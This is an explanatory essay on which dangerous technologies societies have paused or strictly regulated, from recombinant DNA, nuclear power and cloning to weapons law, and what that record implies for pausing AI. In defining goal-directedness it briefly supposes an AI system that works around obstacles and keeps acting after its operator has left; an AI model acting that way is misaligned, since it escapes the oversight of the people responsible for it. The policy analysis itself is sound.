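# Which dangerous technologies can be paused or strictly regulated, and how autonomous, goal-directed AI differs

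## What it means to pause or strictly regulate a technology

Technological restraint is the choice to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could otherwise develop or use. Its record is mixed. In the 1970s molecular biologists halted early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material from different organisms joined in a laboratory), assessed the danger and resumed work under tighter safety rules. The United States renounced biological weapons, and an international treaty against them followed in 1972. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, spread. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. By 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs, and India and Pakistan later acquired nuclear weapons. Understanding why restraint held in some cases and failed in others now matters most for artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that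 act without a person approving each step.

### Instruments and stages

Authorities have five main instruments. A ban forbids an activity with no end date. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A pause, or moratorium, halts an activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met, as in the recombinant DNA case. Licensing before use allows an activity only after an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. Strict regulation means this kind of licensing, as opposed to rules that punish harm afterwards, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to new medicines. Non-proliferation lets those who already have a technology keep it and tries to prevent everyone else from getting it. The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Limits on use let states own a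 technology but forbid certain uses of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture.

These instruments act at different stages of a technology's life. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check, notes that regulation can restrict access to the underlying technology, or a weapon's development, production or use. A finer division is research, development, production, possession and use. A rule against use leaves every other application open, but it also leaves the arsenal in place, so a government can break the rule quickly. Banning the research instead would prevent the danger from arising, but people would also lose the technology's benefits.

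Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve pauses, including halts to commercial whaling, nuclear testing and human cloning, and found that they served three purposes. Some buy time to assess and manage a risk, some mark a position in a conflict of principle, and some help parties negotiate an agreement. The purpose affects how a pause should end. A pause for negotiation can end on a set date, but a pause for risk assessment has no natural end date, because nobody knows in advance when the assessment will be good enough.

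Proposals on geoengineering, the deliberate modification of the climate, show how hard it is to set terms for ending a pause. The Overshoot Commission, an international panel, recommended a moratorium on large-scale interventions without naming an end date. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends the omission on the grounds that the commission's two preconditions, enough research for an informed decision and an adequate governance framework, could not be codified in advance. With such open conditions, people may never agree that they have been met. Just Security, a law and policy site, warns that even a carefully drafted moratorium would be hard to undo, and that people tend to remember moratoria as stricter than their terms. It gives the example of a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to SRM360, an information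 site on solar geoengineering, that decision is non-binding, invites countries to consider a prohibition, exempts small field experiments and names the conditions for lifting the prohibition.

### What counts as success

Judging whether a restraint worked requires knowing who complied, for how long, and whether anyone would have built the technology without the restraint.

High compliance with a rule can be misleading, because the parties most willing to sign are often those who needed the rule least. Just Security raises this worry about geoengineering, where a moratorium might constrain only the states, funders and scientists already inclined to behave responsibly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also points out that an AI agreement would protect its members only if non-parties were cautious, far behind, deterred or otherwise blocked from dangerous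 work.

Whether a pause lasts long enough depends on its purpose. The recombinant DNA halt was short, but it did what its organisers wanted, because they meant it to last only until they understood the risk better. A halt of the same length would fail if the aim were to stop anyone from ever building a technology.

The hardest part of identifying restraint is establishing that the technology would otherwise have been built. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that states and firms abandoned or never built. Maas observes that people tend to explain such cases away by assuming that the technology was never viable. He thinks this makes them too pessimistic about restraint, since unbuilt weapons are remembered less than those that exist. He also grants that in some of his cases the decision-makers did drop a project because they thought it unworkable or too expensive.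 Those cases are weak evidence that a working technology can be restrained.

The absence of a disaster does not by itself show that experts judged a technology's risks correctly. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, makes this point in *Social Control of Technological Risks* about recombinant DNA and about particle colliders, which a few physicists feared might set off a runaway process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed both risks, the research went ahead and nothing terrible happened. The experts may have judged well, or they may have known too little to judge and been lucky.

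A licensing authority can meet its safety mandate by approving almost nothing, but such a regime is in practice close to a ban. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a debate on pausing AI, says that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, and that the commission managed this by preventing the construction of any plants until 2023. Both claims are exaggerated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979 and reactors with older permits kept opening for decades.

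### Wanting restraint and being able to enforce it

Restraint lasts only if the actors who matter want it and are able to check one another's compliance and respond to breaches. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presents the contrast between chemical and nuclear weapons as the best illustration of the first condition. Nearly all states have agreed to give up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept arsenals that they consider too valuable to surrender.

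The second condition is harder to meet between states than within one. A national regulator can use courts and police to enforce its rules. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that no outside body can force a state that violates an arms control agreement to comply. States therefore rely on reciprocity, in which each keeps to the terms because the others would otherwise stop doing so. Reciprocity works only for conduct that the other side can observe, which is why arms control emphasizes verification, the means by which one party checks that another is complying.

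Either condition can hold without the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts over a dozen nuclear arms control agreements with international verification, going back more than fifty years, yet the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Governments were willing to renounce biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty they agreed to had no system of inspections.

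### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing complicates both conditions. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that societies can still change a technology's direction in its early years, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called this later state entrenchment. By then firms have invested, users have arranged their lives around the product, and a constituency will fight to keep it. The car is a typical case. Manufacturers put millions of polluting vehicles on the road before governments began to clean them up.

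Collingridge advised societies to keep technology controllable by favouring technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and by keeping several options open. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but omit these remedies. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He added that competition between firms or nations makes the problem worse, because rivals concentrate on moving faster along one path and stop looking for others.

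Parson tested Collingridge's dilemma against four decades of regulation and found the tension real but often manageable. New technologies frequently cause harm in familiar ways, such as smoke from combustion, which regulators understand from the start. Nuclear power is a more telling case because Collingridge regarded it as the clearest example of the dilemma. Parson puts the projected radiation deaths among the public at zero for Three Mile Island and roughly zero for the 2011 Fukushima accident, though the evacuation around Fukushima killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed some thirty-five people in the short term, and a further 4,000 cancer deaths are projected, though authorities differ widely on that estimate. By comparison, coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010.

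In Parson's explanation, regulators knew little about nuclear risk but had strong control over the technology. Because there were few facilities, operators were technically competent and people generally dreaded an accident, regulators could demand several layers of protection without knowing exactly which they needed. In this account, the large plants that Collingridge counted against nuclear power helped regulators. The two views are compatible, since a few large plants are both hard to replace and easy to monitor.

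*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions in the dilemma about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and questions all of them for fields in which science and technology have merged. The assumption about power matters most for dangerous technologies that several states pursue at once, because no single authority controls them, early or late in their development.

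### Joy's case for relinquishment

One response to the dilemma is to act early, despite knowing little about the technology's effects. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) is the best-known case for this. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. He expected nanotechnology to yield machines that build things molecule by molecule.

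Joy contrasted the newer technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes generally required large-scale activity. He thought the newer technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the organisms or machines could also copy themselves after their release. Private companies were developing these technologies for profit, so he expected far stronger commercial pressure to continue than there had been for weapons from government laboratories.

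He then argued that a defensive shield against replicating machines would itself be dangerous, since it might attack the living world it was meant to protect. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The option he saw remaining was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This restricts research, the earliest of the five stages and the one where intervening requires giving up the most.

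Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so a state that develops them does the hard part for its enemies. This argument is strong when applied to weapons but less convincing for technologies that also cure diseases and make money. Joy acknowledged that verification becomes harder as relinquished work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and that his three technologies do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses. He proposed checks like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report violations. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

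Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Joy had thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened. Maas calls Joy's picture of the risks outdated in some ways but considers his underlying question, whether people could relinquish a powerful technology if they had to, still open and neglected.

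### What a pause on AI would stop

Parson listed AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because one name covers too many different things. A rule based on the name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, much as researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Defining some basic terms makes it clearer what a rule should cover.

Most leading AI systems are models, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the output. The result is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both require compute, or processing power, which in practice comes from specialised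 chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. A single answer takes very little compute, but millions of answers together take a lot. An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop, so that it takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.

The five stages apply fairly directly to AI. Research is the search for better methods, and development is mostly training. Possession means holding the weights, and use means inference, including running agents. Weapons inspectors can look for factories at the production stage, but this stage almost disappears for AI because copying a model costs almost nothing.

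Most proposals therefore aim at training. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the debate that followed could find nobody to defend that version. One objection was that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would stop nothing. Another was that chips would keep improving during the pause, creating a "compute overhang". Progress would then resume with a jump, which leaves less room to find and correct faults than gradual change. Some participants preferred a pause just before systems became dangerous, which requires someone to recognise that moment. Others wanted a halt until a regulator was in place, or a total stop.

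David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) describes a pause that depends on a regulator. Existing systems would stay in service, and academic research on them would continue. Future models would fall into three classes: prohibited, subject to approval, and free to release. The prohibitions would have no end date, but safety experts could relax them for a type of system once they agreed it was safe. This combines a ban, a pause and licensing, and it needs a standing authority because fixed rules would soon be out of date. For example, as algorithms improve, a given level of capability requires less compute, so a compute limit allows more capable models every year unless the authority keeps lowering it.

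Whether any such scheme could hold for AI depends on AI's properties, and explanations of past successes and failures point to five: usefulness, ease of checking, diffusion, autonomy and goal-directedness. Usefulness is what an actor gives up by going without the technology. Ease of checking depends largely on distinguishability, or how easily an inspector can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Diffusion is the spread to new actors of the ability to make or use a technology, and the faster it happens, the less time there is to reach agreement. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a human deciding or approving each step. A goal-directed system also chooses its actions by whether they bring about some outcome and changes them when something obstructs it. It may go on doing so after its operator has left, unlike a stored warhead, which does nothing until someone fires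 it.

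## Technologies that were held back, and what the record can prove

Only historical cases can show whether usefulness, ease of checking and the other properties explain restraint. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates in a public longlist, from cancelled weapons to inventions that arrived centuries later than they could have. He scores each case for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons would transfer to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He calls the list preliminary and the scores subjective. He also says that many entries need further investigation, so the 160 are only leads, and some will turn out not to be cases of restraint.

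### Delays and abandonments

Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog gives six causes of long delays:

- Nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle of 1733, a simple device that sped up the work.
- People misread the law. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
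- Local taste favoured something else, as Maas thinks it did with early electric cars.
- A government imposed the delay. His example is the control of firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, which lasted 250 years.
- Officials fought one another, which slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices drew money and attention elsewhere. Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, may have lost decades because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach.

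Of these causes, only government policy involves anyone holding a technology back on purpose.

His cases of deliberate abandonment are more relevant to a pause. The United States dropped several exotic nuclear weapons because of worries about risk and treaty commitments, including a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet, which uses a reactor to heat incoming air. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon that was never built, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. Other projects ended for more ordinary reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and French hovertrains ended because of conflicts of interest among officials. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year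 programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to applied computing.

Several entries are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Japan's shoguns controlled gun making but did not abolish guns, and villagers kept using them against animals that ate their crops. American aircraft stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before states signed a treaty against weather modification, although Maas credits treaties with ending the practice. He also lists Project Westford, a plan to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The United States did launch the needles, in 1963, and lost interest as communications satellites improved.

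The nuclear ramjet is stronger evidence because the engine worked. American engineers ran its reactor at full power on the ground in 1964. The government cancelled the missile it was meant to power within weeks, partly because ballistic missiles could already do the same job and partly because nobody had a safe way to test a flying reactor. That decision held for decades, but it did not bind other governments. Russia later took up the idea and in October 2025 claimed a long test flight of a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

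### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

The survey comes closest to a proper count for nuclear weapons programmes. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 of these programmes, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so roughly 22 to 29 of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. Sweden and Switzerland studied the bomb and gave it up. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them around 1990.

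Unlike most of the survey, this count includes failures of restraint as well as successes, but it is still a loose measure. A state that only "considered" a programme may have held a few meetings and produced a feasibility report, so it would have given up little by stopping. Some of the states that gave up their programmes were also under American military protection, so they still had nuclear deterrence without weapons of their own.

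A larger limitation is that each decision covered one country, while the weapon continued to exist elsewhere. If each of 31 states independently had a 71 per cent chance of stopping (22 out of 31), the chance that all of them would stop would be about one in 40,000. The decisions were not independent, since a neighbour's bomb encourages a state to build its own and a treaty discourages it. But even when most states stop, the chance that all of them will can be close to zero. How much this matters for AI depends on whether the danger comes from many systems or could come from one.

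### Why some projects were easy to stop

Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped actors stop on their own. A long development path with an uncertain payoff gives sceptics many chances to cancel the project. If it yields no profitable product along the way, it also depends on its sponsor's budget. When a single institution has strong control, one decision can end the work. Public aversion makes it politically damaging to continue.

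He judges all of these absent or weaker in AI, and the contrast with DARPA's cancelled programme suggests why. That programme depended heavily on one sponsor, which could end it by moving the money. Today, several companies in more than one country sell each generation of models while they work on the next. If one company stops, its customers can go to another. Maas adds that AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

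He still argues against fatalism. He thinks the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than rational self-interest would predict and better than many people expected at the time. In a few cases the motive seems to have been real concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure. If so, people can give up a technology that works, and law and politics can influence that choice.

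### Resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, sets a stricter test than Maas does. It counts a case only if some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and gave it up over harms that would not directly affect that actor. This excludes projects that offered too little value. It also excludes developers who stop because they fear the product would kill them, so the project tests the influence of ethics, norms and regulation more than that of self-preservation. Its researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking others and reading related work, then choose promising ones to study.

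AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also names candidates the group has not yet examined, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year. It also estimates that challenge trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

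According to Korzekwa, social norms did much to hold these technologies back, especially when they backed enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing in medicine as well as its licence. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. But a taboo is fragile if one respected scientist can break it. A small scientific community kept geoengineering off limits until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on cooling the planet with aerosols. Within two years the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold.

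Korzekwa's own main doubt is about who would have received the benefits. Pfizer and Moderna could not have collected the value of every life that an earlier vaccine would have saved, and no power company is paid for cleaner air. The temptation to any one actor may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. It is therefore unclear how much temptation, as the group defines it, anyone resisted. Korzekwa expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. But he also thought in 2023 that the public was ready to support concrete limits on AI, which would supply some of the aversion that Maas had found missing a year earlier.

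### Nuclear power under heavy regulation

Nuclear power is the clearest of these cases, because different countries made opposite choices about the same technology. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and eventually got about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its four plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum after the Fukushima accident. Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima and shut its last reactors in April 2023.

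The United States never banned nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The country has completed only two reactors that it started after 1978, both begun in 2013 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts calls this almost a moratorium in practice. Its researchers could not tell whether activists intended the result or whether the commission had no reason to care about new construction.

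Restraint on this scale was expensive. AI Impacts assumes that under different rules, nuclear electricity in the United States could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the country's electricity would then save $16 billion a year, not counting the deaths from air pollution it would prevent. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. They valued the reduction in waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion.

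Regulation was probably not the only cause of nuclear power's decline in the United States. Growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, borrowing became more expensive, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders before the Three Mile Island accident. Estimates of what nuclear power would have cost under less strict rules are also uncertain, though South Korea has built reactors at about a quarter of the American cost.

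Limits on building also slowed improvement. Korzekwa notes that the cost of nuclear plants fell at a steady rate as capacity grew, until about 1970. After that, builders had fewer projects to learn from and fewer chances to try new designs. Practical skills can also fade. Maas's essay *Technically Lost* describes Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads. American weapons makers lost the knowledge of how to produce it in the late 1980s and had to work it out again in the 2000s. Maas finds almost no technology that people have lost for good, but in some cases practical skill faded in little more than a decade after production stopped. A long pause can therefore slow a restart, even if it doesn't make it impossible.

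Advocates of a halt on AI cite nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, lists nuclear power among dozens of tightly regulated fields, along with medicines, housing and even hairdressing. The argument is that societies able to obstruct useful technologies could also obstruct a deadly one. Examples like hairdressing prove only that a government can control people under its own laws, which few opponents of a halt dispute. They don't show what happens when a rival country declines to join.

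Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, draw the opposite conclusion. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants were close substitutes. Korzekwa argues that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so cutting construction by 90 per cent removes much of it. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, an equally large cut in the number of AI systems built would still leave the world at risk.

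### What the record hides and what it inflates

To calculate a success rate for restraint, we would need to know how often people tried to hold a technology back and how often they succeeded. Maas's list mostly contains apparent successes, and AI Impacts chooses its cases because they look promising, so neither can give us that rate. Both can still show that restraint sometimes happens, which is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can.

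Both lists also leave out forgotten cases of restraint, and Maas thinks forgetting such cases makes people too pessimistic about restraint. He makes a similar point about older societies in *No True Scotland*. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers hundreds of feet tall near modern Peshawar. Lightning burned them down, and they are now far less familiar than the stone ruins of Rome. He therefore recommends accepting unusual cases as evidence, even from remote societies. That is sensible for finding out what is possible, but it doesn't help estimate what is likely, because accepting more unusual cases also brings in more doubtful ones.

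Forgotten cases make restraint look rarer than it was, while the unworkable or unprofitable projects on Maas's list make it look more common. Nobody knows which error is larger, because the forgotten cases cannot be counted, though researchers can check the doubtful projects on the list.

Early electric cars show how difficult it can be to separate cultural causes from technical ones. In 1900 American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol cars, but within two decades petrol cars dominated the market. Maas attributes the change to culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A more obvious explanation is that early batteries were heavy and gave a short range. Electric cars returned to the mass market only after batteries had become several times better. The two explanations arguably overlap, since electric cars seemed feminine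 partly because they made short trips and needed no hand crank, and stronger demand might have funded better batteries sooner.

British dairies used electric milk floats, for which neither touring nor image mattered, for much of the twentieth century on short, fixed rounds with many stops. Electric vehicles survived where a short range did no harm, which suggests that the battery mattered more than taste. Under either explanation, buyers were choosing between products and nobody was trying to hold electric cars back, so the case is weak evidence on whether a government or an industry could stop a technology that it wanted.

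Better evidence would come from work that people could do and had reason to do, but stopped because of its dangers. There are several candidates in biological research.

### Pauses on biological research

The recombinant DNA pause began with an experiment planned in 1971 by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. He intended to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the work. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked laboratories everywhere to defer certain experiments. These would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. No law required laboratories to comply,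 but none is known to have broken the pause.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume behind safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as evidence grew that the risk was lower than first feared. Researchers followed the rules less strictly once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

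Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might become dangerous. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. After a series of accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, and a campaign by worried scientists, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

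It was difficult from the start to define which work the halt covered. The NIH soon exempted some of the affected projects. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses that it was helping to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics still dispute that decision. In December 2017 the government replaced the halt with a form of licensing, under which projects were reviewed individually before funding. It announced broader rules in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, to last until his science office replaces those rules.

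Human cloning became a practical prospect in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning a human being and asked private laboratories to hold off. Congress never passed a national ban, but many other countries did. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning, though dozens of states opposed it. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but gave no proof, and nobody has confirmed a human clone since.

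It is hard to say how much restraint explains the absence of human cloning, because cloning attempts usually fail. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and when Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to obtain two surviving infants. Few doctors would accept those odds for a child, even without a law. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a counterexample to their view that people cannot forgo useful technologies. But they add that a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, because the clones would have to grow up first. On their account, one generation of abstention therefore proves little, which is a fair objection.

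Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 Berg and 17 others, from seven countries, called for a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, on using the method to make babies. Governments did not adopt the moratorium as a global agreement, though many already prohibited the practice and China later made it a specific crime.

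His breach did not start a race. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, but the Russian health ministry called it premature. Safer methods, notably screening embryos before pregnancy, can prevent most of the inherited diseases that editing might address, so a clinic would have gained little from being second. Commercial interest has since returned. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced $30 million for research on editing embryos and said it would not proceed to births unless the method proved safe.

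The newest case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each major type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems, viruses and predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread without natural checks. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells themselves. The group asked laboratories not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They thought that making one was at least a decade away.

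Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. The 2024 proposal would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting medicines. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou builds mirror-image molecular machinery, has argued against stopping that more basic work. The case is a weak test of restraint so far, because no laboratory has had to forgo work it was able to do.

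| Case | Who asked | What stopped | How long | Who could defect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | Any capable laboratory | Safety rules replaced the pause |
| Gain-of-function | White House, after warnings from scientists | US funding for making certain viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017; ordered again in May 2025 | Privately funded and foreign laboratories | Project reviews replaced the first halt; the second was to last until new rules |
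| Human cloning | Governments, after Dolly | Attempts to create a cloned child | Since 1997 | Private clinics, and states without a ban | No end date; national laws maintain it |
| Heritable genome editing | Scientists, in 2015 and again in 2019 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Since 2015, with He's breach in 2018 | Fertility clinics and small teams | No end date and no global moratorium |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists | Plans to build mirror bacteria | Since December 2024 | Nobody yet; later, well-equipped laboratories | Continues, without a binding international rule |

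Each of these pauses covered a narrow activity and allowed related work to continue. Biologists could still clone animals, edit the cells of sick patients and study natural viruses, so they could support a pause without giving up their careers. In most cases, the first warnings came from people who understood the work and whose colleagues would listen to them. The researchers also depended on universities, public funders and journals, which could punish a breach without police or inspectors.

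When the pauses began, none of the halted experiments was earning large revenues, and no government believed its security depended on being first. Someone who broke a pause might become famous but would not gain so large a lead that others had to follow. This helps explain why He's experiment remained an isolated breach. The insulin case also suggests that commercial incentives matter, since researchers broke the later safety rules when they were close to a commercially valuable result.

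The evidence is also weaker for longer pauses. Recombinant DNA is the best example of scientists stopping work they could do and badly wanted to do, and they stopped for seven months. The gain-of-function halt lasted three years, but it applied only to one government's funding and allowed exceptions. Cloning has stayed off limits for almost three decades, but low demand and a high failure rate helped. None of the five cases involved every country stopping, for decades, something that already worked and made money, which is what advocates of a lasting halt on the most capable AI are asking for.

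## Usefulness and the availability of substitutes

Most laboratories that observed the pauses in biology gave up little. According to many accounts of arms control, states likewise give up what they do not need. A state may not need a technology because it works badly, or because something else does the same job at an acceptable cost. Substitutes therefore matter as much as the technology's own merits, since a state loses little by abandoning even a very useful technology if a good replacement exists.

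### What makes a weapon easy or hard to regulate

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), American law professor Sean Watts reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. He identified six traits that affect whether states accept limits: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

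He thinks effectiveness may matter most, and he divides it into access and dominance. Access is the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries provide it because burning fuel gets into bunkers, and they remain lawful against soldiers despite the suffering they cause. Dominance is the capacity to decide a war. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and the states that own them have repeatedly refused to let the law of war set specific rules for their use. By contrast, states agreed with little argument in 1980 to ban weapons that injure mainly with fragments invisible to X-rays, such as glass. As far as anyone knows, no army had ever deployed such weapons widely, and they offered no particular advantage.

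Novelty has no consistent effect on whether a weapon can be restricted. Soldiers readily accept a weapon that resembles one they know, as a missile resembles a catapult shot, and are more suspicious of an unprecedented one, such as gas. But states resisted early limits on submarines, which were just as unfamiliar. Deployment more consistently makes restriction harder, because armies defend what they have already bought and trained with. The United States, Russia and China invested most heavily in landmines and cluster munitions, and all three have stayed out of the treaties that ban them.

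Medical compatibility means that army surgeons know how to treat the wounds a weapon causes. Ordinary bullets are medically compatible and have proved hard to restrict, while blinding lasers, which cause damage that no doctor can repair, were easier to ban. A weapon is disruptive if it threatens the existing military or social order. Powerful states want to suppress such weapons, but Watts finds that their efforts nearly always fail. For example, armies kept using the crossbow, which threatened the supremacy of mounted nobles, after the Lateran Council of 1139 condemned it.

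Notoriety, or public disgust, can work against the other traits. Landmines were effective and common, yet campaigners persuaded most of the world's governments to renounce them in a 1997 treaty. Usefulness still mattered in the long run. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had joined the treaty when a land invasion seemed unlikely, and in 2025 they gave notice that they were leaving.

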